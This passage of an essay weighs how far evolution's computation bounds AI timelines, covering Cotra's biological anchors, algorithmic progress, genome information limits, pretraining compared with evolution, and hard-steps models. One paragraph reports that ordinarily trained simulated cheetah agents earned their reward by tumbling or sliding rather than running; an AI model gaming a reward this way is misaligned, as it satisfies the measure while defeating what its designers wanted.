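The better reply is to concede much of the objection. Holden Karnofsky, a former co-head of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful for setting bounds on timelines, as he explained in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Ahuja and Schmidt likewise treat the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound. If human methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, training should not need more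 computation than evolution used.

This reply defends the anchor as an estimate of how much computation would be enough for general intelligence, but that doesn't help sceptics. If a hiker wanders for a year before finding a lake, we know that a year of walking is enough to reach it, but the lake could still be ten minutes from the road. To conclude that general intelligence is far off, a sceptic has to show that it needs *at least* something like evolution's computation, and neither Cotra nor Shulman and Bostrom offer any evidence for a minimum.

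The upper limit is not completely secure either, because it holds only if the same amount of computation would produce intelligence again. It would rise by several orders of magnitude if simulating the environment took a lot of computation or if Earth was unusually lucky. These corrections matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether general intelligence is possible at all with enough computing, but the corrected figure would still be an upper limit, not a minimum.

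### Fifteen orders of magnitude

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the largest models used more, perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

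Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation, 10^41 operations, is 10^15 times the 10^26 used to train Claude. The worms in her estimate would do as much computation as the whole training run in about ten seconds. At her rate for the human brain, the run equals the computation of about 100 people's brains over their first 30 years. Training is therefore much closer in scale to human lifetimes than to evolution. Before any allowance for savings, the other estimates put the gap between 14 and 34 orders of magnitude, with the highest figure coming from Meandering Moose's count of atoms.

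The comparison makes AI development look somewhat more efficient than it was, because evolution's total includes every failed design, while the figure for Claude leaves out the experiments and abandoned models that came before it. Even if all of that work had taken 1,000 times as much computation as the final run, the gap would still be 12 orders of magnitude.

The significance of this gap depends on whether these models are generally intelligent. If they are, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas would say because of their breadth, then 10^26 FLOP was enough, and Cotra's anchor overestimated the computation needed by a factor of at least a quadrillion. The size of evolution's search would then be a very bad guide to how hard general intelligence is to engineer, and the sceptical argument would fail because it assumes otherwise. Some of the saving came from better methods, and some came from using evolution's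 results, since Claude learned from text written by people. The gap therefore doesn't show that evolution was a quadrillion times less efficient than Anthropic.

If today's models are not generally intelligent, we can learn much less from the gap between their training computation and evolution's. General intelligence might require 10^27 FLOP or 10^40, or it might require an idea that no amount of computation would replace. Knowing how far current training is below an upper limit doesn't help us choose between these possibilities.

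The lack of success so far should change a forecast only a little. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, 18 orders of magnitude below Cotra's anchor of 10^41. Suppose someone thought then that the compute required was equally likely to fall in any of those 18. Training runs have since covered three of them. If none was enough, the chance that the next order of magnitude will be enough rises from one in 18 to one in 15, and the expected requirement rises by only one and a half orders of magnitude. A sceptic who puts nearly all the probability close to 10^41 needs some other reason for doing so.

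Proving theorems and learning unfamiliar games evidently don't need 10^41 FLOP. Judgment or physical skill might still need far more computation than language models have had, and the slow progress of household robots gives this some support. But nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP comes from creatures at the level of a worm, and it is hard to see why an engineer would have to repeat that computation to produce good judgment.

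Matching evolution by brute force is out of reach, as the sceptical argument assumes. A million processors that each perform 10^15 FLOP/s would need about three trillion years to perform 10^41 operations. The sceptics would be right if general intelligence required that much computation, but their argument depends on ruling out shortcuts.

### Why Cotra's forecast was too slow

Cotra's forecast for transformative AI centred on the 2050s. She moved her estimate to 2040 in 2022, and according to Astral Codex Ten, informed estimates in early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In his review, Alexander attributes most of the error to a single input other than the evolution anchor.

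The forecast depended on how quickly *effective* computation grows, meaning the number of operations available for training multiplied by how much researchers have improved what each operation achieves. Cotra predicted the first factor well, including the enormous spending on data centres. She based the second mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match an early program called AlexNet fell about 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by half every 16 months. She suspected that progress on such a narrow, well-defined task would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she assumed a slower rate.

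Algorithms improved by about 200% a year, much faster than the roughly 30% Cotra had expected. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the big improvements, while the most advanced language models still had plenty of room for big improvements.

Alexander takes these numbers from a report card by John Crox, who used measurements from Epoch AI to check Cotra's model and a later version by Tom Davidson. The forecasters had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, it would grow about 600-fold at the expected rate and 140,000-fold at the actual rate. With the measured rates, Davidson's version predicts general AI in 2030 instead of 2043.

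The choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out. Alexander found that keeping only a brain-based anchor, with training examples lasting hours to days, barely changed the result. The forecast's failure is therefore not evidence about how much computation evolution used. It does show that a model with many carefully argued parts can depend almost entirely on one or two of them, as the blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the component she had spent the least time on.

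Yudkowsky's record in the review is mixed. As of early 2026, Alexander saw no change of method large enough to make Cotra's measurements meaningless, and progress had mostly followed smooth trends. But Yudkowsky had also argued that general AI would arrive before 2050 even if the existing approach was slow, because researchers would then look for a new one. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right, although the existing approach sped up instead.

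Anthropic's disclosure also suggests that algorithmic progress is underestimated. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the modest size of the training runs to rapid progress in algorithms, and thinks computation is no longer enough to judge what a model can do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Both work at Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other developers may need more computation for the same result.

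If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the computation needed for any given ability falls tenfold about every two years. A Claude run of 10^26 FLOP would then match a run of roughly 10^29 FLOP using the methods of 2020, to which Cotra's anchor applied. That already closes about three of the 15 orders of magnitude. The trend comes from abilities that AI developers have learned to measure and improve. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that it extends to judgment or dexterity, but would have to argue this from the record of AI research, because the amount of computation evolution used is irrelevant to that question.

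## What evolution stored in the genome and what a model takes from human text

An animal inherits the results of evolution's search mainly through its genome, which is small. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. If nervous systems performed 10^41 operations over the course of evolution, as Cotra's evolution anchor assumes, that is more than 10^31 operations for each bit of the genome.

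The genome probably contains much less information than this. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) puts the part under detectable selection at less than 15% of the genome, which would be at most 116 megabytes. Many different sequences would work equally well in that part, so each of its base pairs probably carries less than two bits. The rest of the genome may still hold a fair amount of information, spread over many sites that each have a tiny effect.

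A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each connected to about a thousand others, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome*. That makes roughly 10^14 connections. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing the target of every connection would take 3.6 × 10^15 bits, without recording how strong each connection is. This is 450 terabytes, or as much data as nearly 600,000 human genomes.

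The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection between them needs only about 91,000 bits. Its genome can hold 200 million bits, enough to store the table 2,000 times. The human genome is too small to hold such a table for the human brain, so it has to contain rules for growing connections instead. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

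### How fast selection can add information

Suppose each pair of parents has four offspring, and two of them survive to breed. Selection then keeps half of each generation, which amounts to one yes-or-no choice, so it should add at most one bit. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a general version of this limit that he first derived in 1995:

maximum gain per generation ≈ log₂(n / 2) bits

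Here n is the number of offspring per pair. With four offspring the limit is one bit, and with 16 it is three. Worden counts information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. If a population goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed over many generations, the species has gained one bit.

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each. If selection can add one bit of information to the genome per generation, it could have added 240,000 bits to our lineage in that time. That is 30 kilobytes, about the size of 5,000 words of plain text.

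This calculation assumes that all selection went into new design, but much of it only preserves existing design. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that mammals miscopy about one base in 100 million each generation, and that selection has to keep removing the harmful errors. Some selection also goes to the immune system and the rest of the body. If the brain gets a tenth of a bit per generation, a figure Worden uses for illustration, the 30 kilobytes falls to three.

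Sexual reproduction could greatly raise the limit. The physicist David MacKay showed this in 1999 with a simple model in which a genome is a string of bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. With genomes of 10,000 random bits, the average individual has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the fitter half breed, the average rises by about 40 in one generation. Mixing the parents' genomes restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain nearly as much. Without mixing, the population soon consists of near-copies of its best members, further improvement depends on new mutations, and the gain falls to about one bit per generation.

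In MacKay's model, sexual populations generally gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the number of useful bits in the genome. For a genome with 10^8 useful bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation, so selection could perfect it in about 10,000 generations. Six million years would be far more than enough time, and the 30-kilobyte limit would no longer apply.

Worden calls MacKay's assumption that fitness is additive absurd. A cell depends on chains of chemical reactions in which every enzyme has to work, so fitness is more like a product than a sum, and one failed enzyme can reduce it to zero. This objection is good for a new organ with many interlocking parts, but weaker for traits such as height, which depend on many genes with small and nearly independent effects.

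Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that does not require MacKay's assumption:

gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, C measures how much its members differ in fitness, and k is 2 when both parents are subject to selection and 1 for asexual reproduction. This allows up to N times as much information as the older limits. Strong selection on a single variant still gains only about one bit per unit of C, because most of the selection goes into making the variant spread faster. Weak selection on many sites is far more efficient, since slightly better odds at each site add up.

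Hledík and colleagues use a population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03 for humans, which gives a limit of 600 bits per generation, or 18 megabytes over 240,000 generations. They doubt that selection ever sustained this rate, because some of it was strong and wasteful and some later reversed direction. Selection could therefore have added anywhere from a few kilobytes to several megabytes of information to our lineage since the split. Even 18 megabytes would be about 2% of the genome's capacity.

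### Why a small addition need not be easy to copy

These numbers support part of the case that abstract reasoning is the easy part of intelligence. Worden concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and that the human brain grew mainly by adding more of the same circuits. He puts the limit for the design of any animal brain at about ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, based on a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations.

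Something that was easy for evolution to add may still be hard for engineers to add. A 30-kilobyte update can greatly improve a program, but it is useless on a computer without that program. Likewise, a genetic update to an ape is useless to a network with random weights. A short description can also be very hard to find. For example, a password of 20 random characters takes up only 20 bytes but is practically impossible to guess.

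Worden also uses the speed limit to reject a proposal by Noam Chomsky and others that a single rapid event, less than 200,000 years ago, gave people the mental operation behind grammar. But the calculation does not rule out a small, lucky change. If the operation needed 24 bits of new design and about 10,000 people were alive, the chance that one of them acquired it is about one in 2,000. That is far above the one-in-a-billion chance below which Worden says we can dismiss an event, and there were about 8,000 generations in which it could have happened.

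### Zador's genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks AI researchers have overestimated the role of learning. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and owes little to clever learning methods. A spider, for example, can build a web soon after birth. Animals that do learn can learn quickly because they start with highly structured brains. In lecture slides, Zador says animal learning is no better than machine learning, which leaves the starting point as the main difference.

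In a small demonstration, Zador's student Nikhil Bhattasali gave a simulated worm a network of only about two dozen neurons, based on the real wiring of *C. elegans*. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Zador works, the worm learned to swim much faster than it did without that wiring.

The genome of an animal with a large brain is too small to list the brain's wiring, so the wiring has to pass through what Zador calls a "genomic bottleneck". Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether the wiring of artificial networks could pass through one too. They used a large network to do a task and a small one as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, which stands for the molecular tags on a cell. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and calculates how strongly to connect them.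 Repeating this for every pair produces the large network.

The researchers trained the large network on the task for a few steps, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and rebuilt the large network from the small one's approximation. After repeating this many times, they measured how well a newly rebuilt network did the task before any training of its own, the equivalent of ability at birth.

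| Task | Compression | Performance "at birth" | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| The video game BeamRider | 492-fold | Nearly the fully trained score | |
| A simulated running cheetah | 4.9-fold | Close to the fully trained score | |

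An untrained network classifies about 10% of the digits and photographs correctly, so the small networks preserved most of what the large ones learned. In BeamRider, performance at birth remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

The cheetah was rewarded for moving forward fast, and networks trained in the ordinary way often earned the reward by tumbling or sliding on their backs. Networks that had passed through the bottleneck ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, these networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than the others, which had to unlearn their tricks. A small genome apparently has room for general solutions but little for tricks that depend on the details of one environment.

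The other evidence that innate structure speeds up learning is mixed. On the photographs, the compressed networks started ahead but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. A network that began with weights for recognising digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than one that began with random weights. But compressed weights from the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as a full copy of the weights did, with 92 times fewer values.

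The compression in these experiments was also far below the several hundred thousand-fold that a human brain would need. The small networks copied their solutions from large networks that were already learning the task by the standard method, which is much more efficient than evolution. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore showed that a great deal of ability can fit into a small description, but not how much searching it takes to find one.

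### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, accepts much of Zador's argument but draws a more hopeful conclusion about language models, which start from random weights. Karpathy (2025) observes in *Animals vs Ghosts* that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning system does. Networks with billions of weights also need a good starting point. Nobody is going to rerun evolution to provide one, but pretraining on the huge amount of text on the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution", works.

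Karpathy and Zador agree that a brain should not start blank. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, describing Zador's views in the GPT-3 era, said that people start with a lot of scripted behaviour that AI lacks. But Karpathy counts pretrained weights as an inheritance that gives later reinforcement learning a starting point, roughly as a zebra's inborn wiring does for its later practice.

In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel objected to the comparison, arguing that evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, because the network develops circuits for learning from its current input while it absorbs facts. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts, and he would like to remove many of them and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving ability.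 That sounds much like passing the network through Zador's bottleneck.

The difference in size supports Patel's argument. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, as much as 180 human genomes. Patel calculates that it stores only about 0.07 bits per token of its training text, so pretraining also compresses heavily. But the model is still large enough to store the dates of battles and the plots of novels, while a genome has room only for what is useful to nearly every member of the species.

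Patel's contrast is slightly too simple, because some knowledge is worth storing in a genome. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that rats are born afraid of the smell of foxes. Genomes also provide drives. A rat in a maze looks for cheese because it gets hungry, without anyone giving it that goal. Pretraining provides nothing comparable, so developers have to add lasting tendencies in later training. The comparison with evolution is weakest on this point, which is also where sceptics who think that models lack goals of their own have their best case.

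Evolution and pretraining also differ greatly in what they preserve. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a generation of animals performs many billions of learning steps and then dies, passing on its genes but almost nothing it learned. People preserve some of what they learn by teaching and writing. A model trained on their text can therefore learn from Euclid's proofs and last year's bug reports, which are not in anyone's genome. This makes pretraining a substitute for schooling at least as much as for evolution.

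### What the text saves

A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses far less computation than evolution's 10^41, but it relies on work that people had already done. If people wrote Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens at one token a second, their brains performed 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP while writing, using Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain. That is 150 times the computation in the training run, and it doesn't include the years they spent learning what they wrote about, or the evolution of their brains. The figure is rough because some of the text is copied or machine-made, but the text clearly contains the results of far more computation than the training run.

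Training a model takes relatively few resources, but this therefore doesn't show that they would be enough to discover intelligence from nothing. A student can learn calculus in a year, but mathematicians worked for many centuries before anyone could invent it. To show that discovering intelligence takes few resources, someone would have to build a system that becomes generally intelligent without learning from people. The usual example of learning from nothing is AlphaZero, which mastered Go without seeing any human games. Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed world and essentially a harder version of noughts and crosses.

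Richard Sutton is trying to move beyond such games. Oak Lab, the company he founded with Khurram Javed, aims to build agents that learn from their own experience rather than from people, according to Sequoia Capital. If such agents became as capable as a squirrel using a modest amount of computing, that would be real evidence that evolution's search was wasteful. The success of language models is much weaker evidence, because they learn from text written by humans, who are themselves a product of that search.

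Developers can reply that they, too, have evolution's results to work with. Karpathy told Patel that he approaches the question with a "hard hat on", wanting to build useful things, and that he wouldn't know how to run evolution anyway. The reply is right about forecasts, because when a company will build intelligence depends on how much work remains once human text is available. How hard it is to discover intelligence from nothing matters for estimating how common it is in the universe. The sceptical argument holds only if developers have no way around evolution's search, and for much of abstract reasoning they evidently found one.

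Sceptics could answer that this workaround can't take a model beyond what people have written. That doesn't seem true of reasoning, since no one had already written down the proofs of 2026. Physical skill is a better case for the sceptics. People rarely write down how to grip a wet mug, and they couldn't describe it well if they tried, because the skill comes from inherited wiring and childhood practice.

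For skills like these, developers need another source, such as recordings of people, simulators or practice with real robots. The amount of information may not be the obstacle, since a newborn zebra's genome contains everything it inherits about running, along with the instructions for the rest of its body. Biologists can read a zebra's DNA, but they would still have to work out how it builds a brain before an engineer could use it to make a robot run.

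## Whether the evolution of intelligence was a matter of luck

Estimates of how much computation evolution used to produce intelligence are based on one planet, where it succeeded. If most planets with life never produce a species that can do mathematics, then that much computation is usually not enough, and engineers who repeated the whole process would probably fail.

The optimists who first drew on evolution did not allow for this. Shulman and Bostrom quote a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, which has two premises:

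1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, then we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Hans Moravec reached the same conclusion by comparing intelligence with flight. But flight evolved separately in birds, bats and insects, which is good evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. As far as we know, human-level intelligence evolved only once, in humans, and we couldn't be asking how hard it was to evolve if it hadn't.

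### What we can learn from our own existence

Shulman and Bostrom imagine two possibilities. In one, brains improve smoothly from the simplest nervous systems upwards, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the other, human-level intelligence takes extraordinary luck, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. In both cases, every species intelligent enough to wonder about its origins will find that evolution produced it, so we can't tell from our own existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them.

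Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias, and a thought experiment shows how the two main rules differ. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates 1,000. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows the set-up. You are one of them, and you learn that your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

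The *self-sampling assumption* tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called your reference class. Here that is everyone in the rooms. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely. A number of ten or lower is certain after heads but has a chance of only 10 in 1,000 after tails, so

P(heads) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence that many observers exist. You therefore multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people it would produce, which gives 1/2 × 10 = 5 for heads and 1/2 × 1,000 = 500 for tails. Before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The low number then favours heads by a factor of 100, so you conclude that heads and tails are equally likely.

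| Probability of heads | Before you see your number | After you see that it is ten or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The same reasoning applies if the rooms are planets. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, the self-sampling assumption gives no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because all such beings come from planets where it did. The self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution. Suppose intelligence appears on one living planet in ten if it is easy to evolve, and on one in ten billion if it is hard. Easy evolution then produces a billion times as many observers, so someone who began by thinking hard evolution a million times as likely would end up thinking easy evolution a thousand times as likely. If the figure for hard evolution is instead Shulman and Bostrom's one planet in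 10^1000, no realistic amount of biological evidence could reverse the conclusion.

The rule most favours the hypothesis that intelligence is fairly common but usually takes billions of years to evolve, and that some later obstacle keeps civilisations from spreading. It favours this over even easier evolution because we arrived 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no sign of anyone else. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few intelligent species would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and earlier civilisations might have colonised the Earth before we could evolve.

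Some philosophers distrust the self-indication assumption because it favours any theory on which enough people exist. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, mention a theory on which every planet has an absurdly large number of copies on "other planes". Anyone who accepted the assumption would find that theory hard to refute. They would also have to become certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us if they gave that even a tiny probability.

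That seems a good reason for caution, especially since the rule leads to a conclusion about biology without using any biological evidence. But the self-sampling assumption has a problem too, because its answer depends on the choice of reference class. If that class includes only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 1/2. A sceptic who thinks human intelligence was a fluke therefore has to reject the self-indication assumption first, and then look for evidence in the history of life.

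### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took about as long to appear on Earth as the planet stays habitable. It took more than four billion years, and the Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years in all, by current estimates. The first period depends on biology and the second on the ageing of the Sun. If the two are unrelated, it would be surprising for them to be about the same length. Evolution should typically need either far less time than a planet has, or far more.

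Carter reasoned that if intelligence typically evolved in far less time than a planet stays habitable, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. He concluded that it typically needs far more time than that, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it evolved before time ran out. On such planets, it will usually have evolved late in the habitable period.

Carter explained the long wait with hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than the time for which a planet stays habitable. Suppose that such a step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in each billion years. The chance that it has happened after t billion years is then about λt. If intelligence needs n hard steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all by time t is about

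λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

We can observe only a planet that succeeded before its habitable time T ran out, so we divide by the same expression with T in place of t. The λs cancel:

P(finished by t, given success by T) = (t / T)ⁿ

About 4.4 billion of the Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years, or 80%, had passed when people appeared. With one hard step, intelligence would evolve this early on 80% of the planets where it evolves at all. That share falls to 41% (0.8⁴) with four steps, 21% with seven and about 1% with 20. The Earth's history is therefore compatible with a handful of hard steps but not with dozens.

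On average, a successful planet has T / (n + 1) years left when it finishes the steps. Four steps fit best if the Earth has 1.1 billion years left. Carter at first proposed only one or two, because he thought the Earth would stay habitable for about ten billion years in total. He later raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Graham, Halevy and Abbot (*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, 2024) argue that life on Earth may last longer than earlier models suggested, which would imply fewer hard steps. If 1.9 billion years are left, the best fit is between two and three. But they point out that a single hard step could be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

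The economist Robin Hanson noticed in 1998 that hard steps take similar times on successful planets whatever their difficulty, so the timing of a step doesn't show how hard it was. He describes the result in *New Hard Steps Results*. In his example, a person has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one success, they took 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks opened faster, but the other three took similar times, although their averages range from 1 to 100 hours. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would open in 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the attempts we hear about.

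### The gap between apes and people

The lineages of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. On Carter's model, hard steps on a successful planet fall at random over the habitable period. Suppose there were seven, and evolution completed the last one only recently. Each of the other six could have happened at any point in the 4.4 billion years before that, so the chance that at least one of them falls in the last six million years is about

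6 × 6 million / 4,400 million = 0.8%

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has happened since the split. The difference between apes and people therefore probably involved at most one fluke, like the single event that Noam Chomsky proposed for grammar, rather than separate flukes for, say, grammar, planning and algebra. This is encouraging for engineers who already have something with an ape's abilities, but a single step could still have been extraordinarily unlikely.

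Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, found an important exception. Carter's model assumes that evolution never loses a step once it has achieved it. If a catastrophe can wipe out the species that achieved a step, the next step has to come before the catastrophe does. Planets where it came too late had to start again and mostly ran out of time, so the vulnerable steps are close together in time on successful planets, even those that no catastrophe ever struck.

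The highest catastrophe rate in their simulations corresponds to about one every 55 million years on Earth. If the second-to-last step was exposed to catastrophes at that rate, the chance that the last two steps both fell within six million years rises from under 1% to about 10%. A new ability confined to one small population of apes might well have been at greater risk than that. I therefore consider "at most one hard step" likely but not established.

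### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The self-sampling assumption lets us learn more from traits that our existence did not depend on. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and we initially consider both equally likely. We would exist in either case. Once we find that bats on Earth echolocate, the 100% figure is 100 times as likely to be right as the 1% figure.

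The same reasoning applies to clever animals that are not our ancestors. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large brains, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Crows hide food and deceive potential thieves, and a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

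Intelligence evolved independently in the lineages of humans and octopuses. Such convergent evolution is hard to reconcile with extreme luck. If evolving an octopus's abilities from a primitive nervous system took a trillion years on average, the chance that a given lineage would do so within 560 million years would be 1 − e^(−0.56/1000), or about one in 1,800. An observation selection effect could explain why our ancestors succeeded despite those odds, but not why the octopus's ancestors did too.

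These animals may still owe their intelligence to luck they shared. Shulman and Bostrom use eyes as an example. Eyes evolved many times in very different forms, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. If it had lacked them, eyes might have been much rarer. Similarly, some obscure feature of the worm-like ancestor may have made large brains possible later. Nervous systems may also have been a fluke. Crows, elephants and people share more recent luck too, because their ancestors all survived the asteroid impact that killed off most of the dinosaurs. If dinosaurs had been keeping cleverer animals from evolving, that impact helped all three.

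Engineers may not need to repeat this luck. If evolution was lucky to find some trick in biological neurons, artificial networks seem to work without it, since their units are much cruder and they have already proved difficult theorems. These networks learned from human text, but they could not have learned to reason from it if their units could not support reasoning.

Crows and octopuses may be clever in a way that evolution could not have developed much further, just as nobody could turn a chess program into a general intelligence by improving it. Comparing how brains develop could help test this. Suppose a crow and an ape solved similar problems with similar circuits, but the circuits grew from different parts of the embryo's brain and in a different order. Evolution would then probably have produced the same design twice, making it less likely that the design was a fluke or a dead end.

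Convergent evolution provides little evidence about how hard it is to get from a crow's or an elephant's abilities to ours, because no other living species has done it. The absence of another such species is weaker evidence of luck than it seems, because the first species to develop advanced technology can spread across its planet in far less time than another would need to catch up. People have driven many animals to extinction, and no other species of human survives. Even if human-level intelligence were easy to evolve from an ape or a crow, the first species to reach it would probably be the only one on its planet to have it.

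### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether any of the steps was improbable. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Biologists suspect these steps were hard mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

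Something might appear to have happened only once for other reasons. The first organisms to acquire an ability may take up all the space and food, so that organisms that begin to evolve it later fail. They may also destroy the conditions in which the ability arose. The oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, made it impossible for life to begin again in the way it first did.

Other cases may have left no trace. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis more than a billion years ago by absorbing a bacterium. Biologists long regarded this as a unique event, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing with a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. We know of just three species of *Paulinella* that photosynthesise. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know about them.

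Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to changes in the environment. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals also need oxygen, which was almost absent for the first 52% of that history. On this account, the Earth was uninhabitable for humans until recently, and each evolutionary step may have followed fairly readily once conditions allowed it. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

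Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that any single step might well have been delayed until the environment was suitable, but that the overall pattern would then be a remarkable coincidence. The steps are roughly evenly spaced, and the typical gap is about as long as the time the Earth has left, both of which the hard-steps model predicts.

The even spacing supports the hard-steps model less than it seems to. Mills and colleagues estimate that the gaps between the five candidate steps range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years, so the longest is only two or three times the shortest. The model predicts gaps that are equal when averaged over many planets, but quite irregular on any one planet. With four gaps, the longest should typically be about ten times the shortest, and the ratio should be three or less only about 10% of the time. Some of the extra regularity may come from the choice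 of candidates, since researchers knew the dates when they drew up their lists, and some treated even spacing as a sign of a hard step.

The time remaining is a better argument for Hanson's side. If oxygen determined the timing, we would still want to know why it reached a breathable level shortly before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and not after a tenth of the time or ten times as long. In *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio gives one possible answer. Life on land needs an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light. If the time an ozone layer takes to form is linked to the star's development, the two timescales Carter thought unrelated are connected, and their similarity does not imply that civilisations are rare.

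### The case that intelligent life is rare

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same dates. Carter's followers assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were, whereas Snyder-Beattie's group fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each would take on average. They used up to four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sex, and intelligence with language. For each step, they initially treated every order of magnitude of the average waiting time as equally likely, from about five minutes (their figure for rapidly dividing bacteria) to 10^19 years. They then updated these probabilities using the fossil dates and corrected for the fact that we could only have observed a success.

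With three steps (life, complex cells and intelligence), they found a 94% probability that a planet like the Earth has less than one chance in a trillion of producing intelligence in time. Before they took the dates into account, the probability was 49%.

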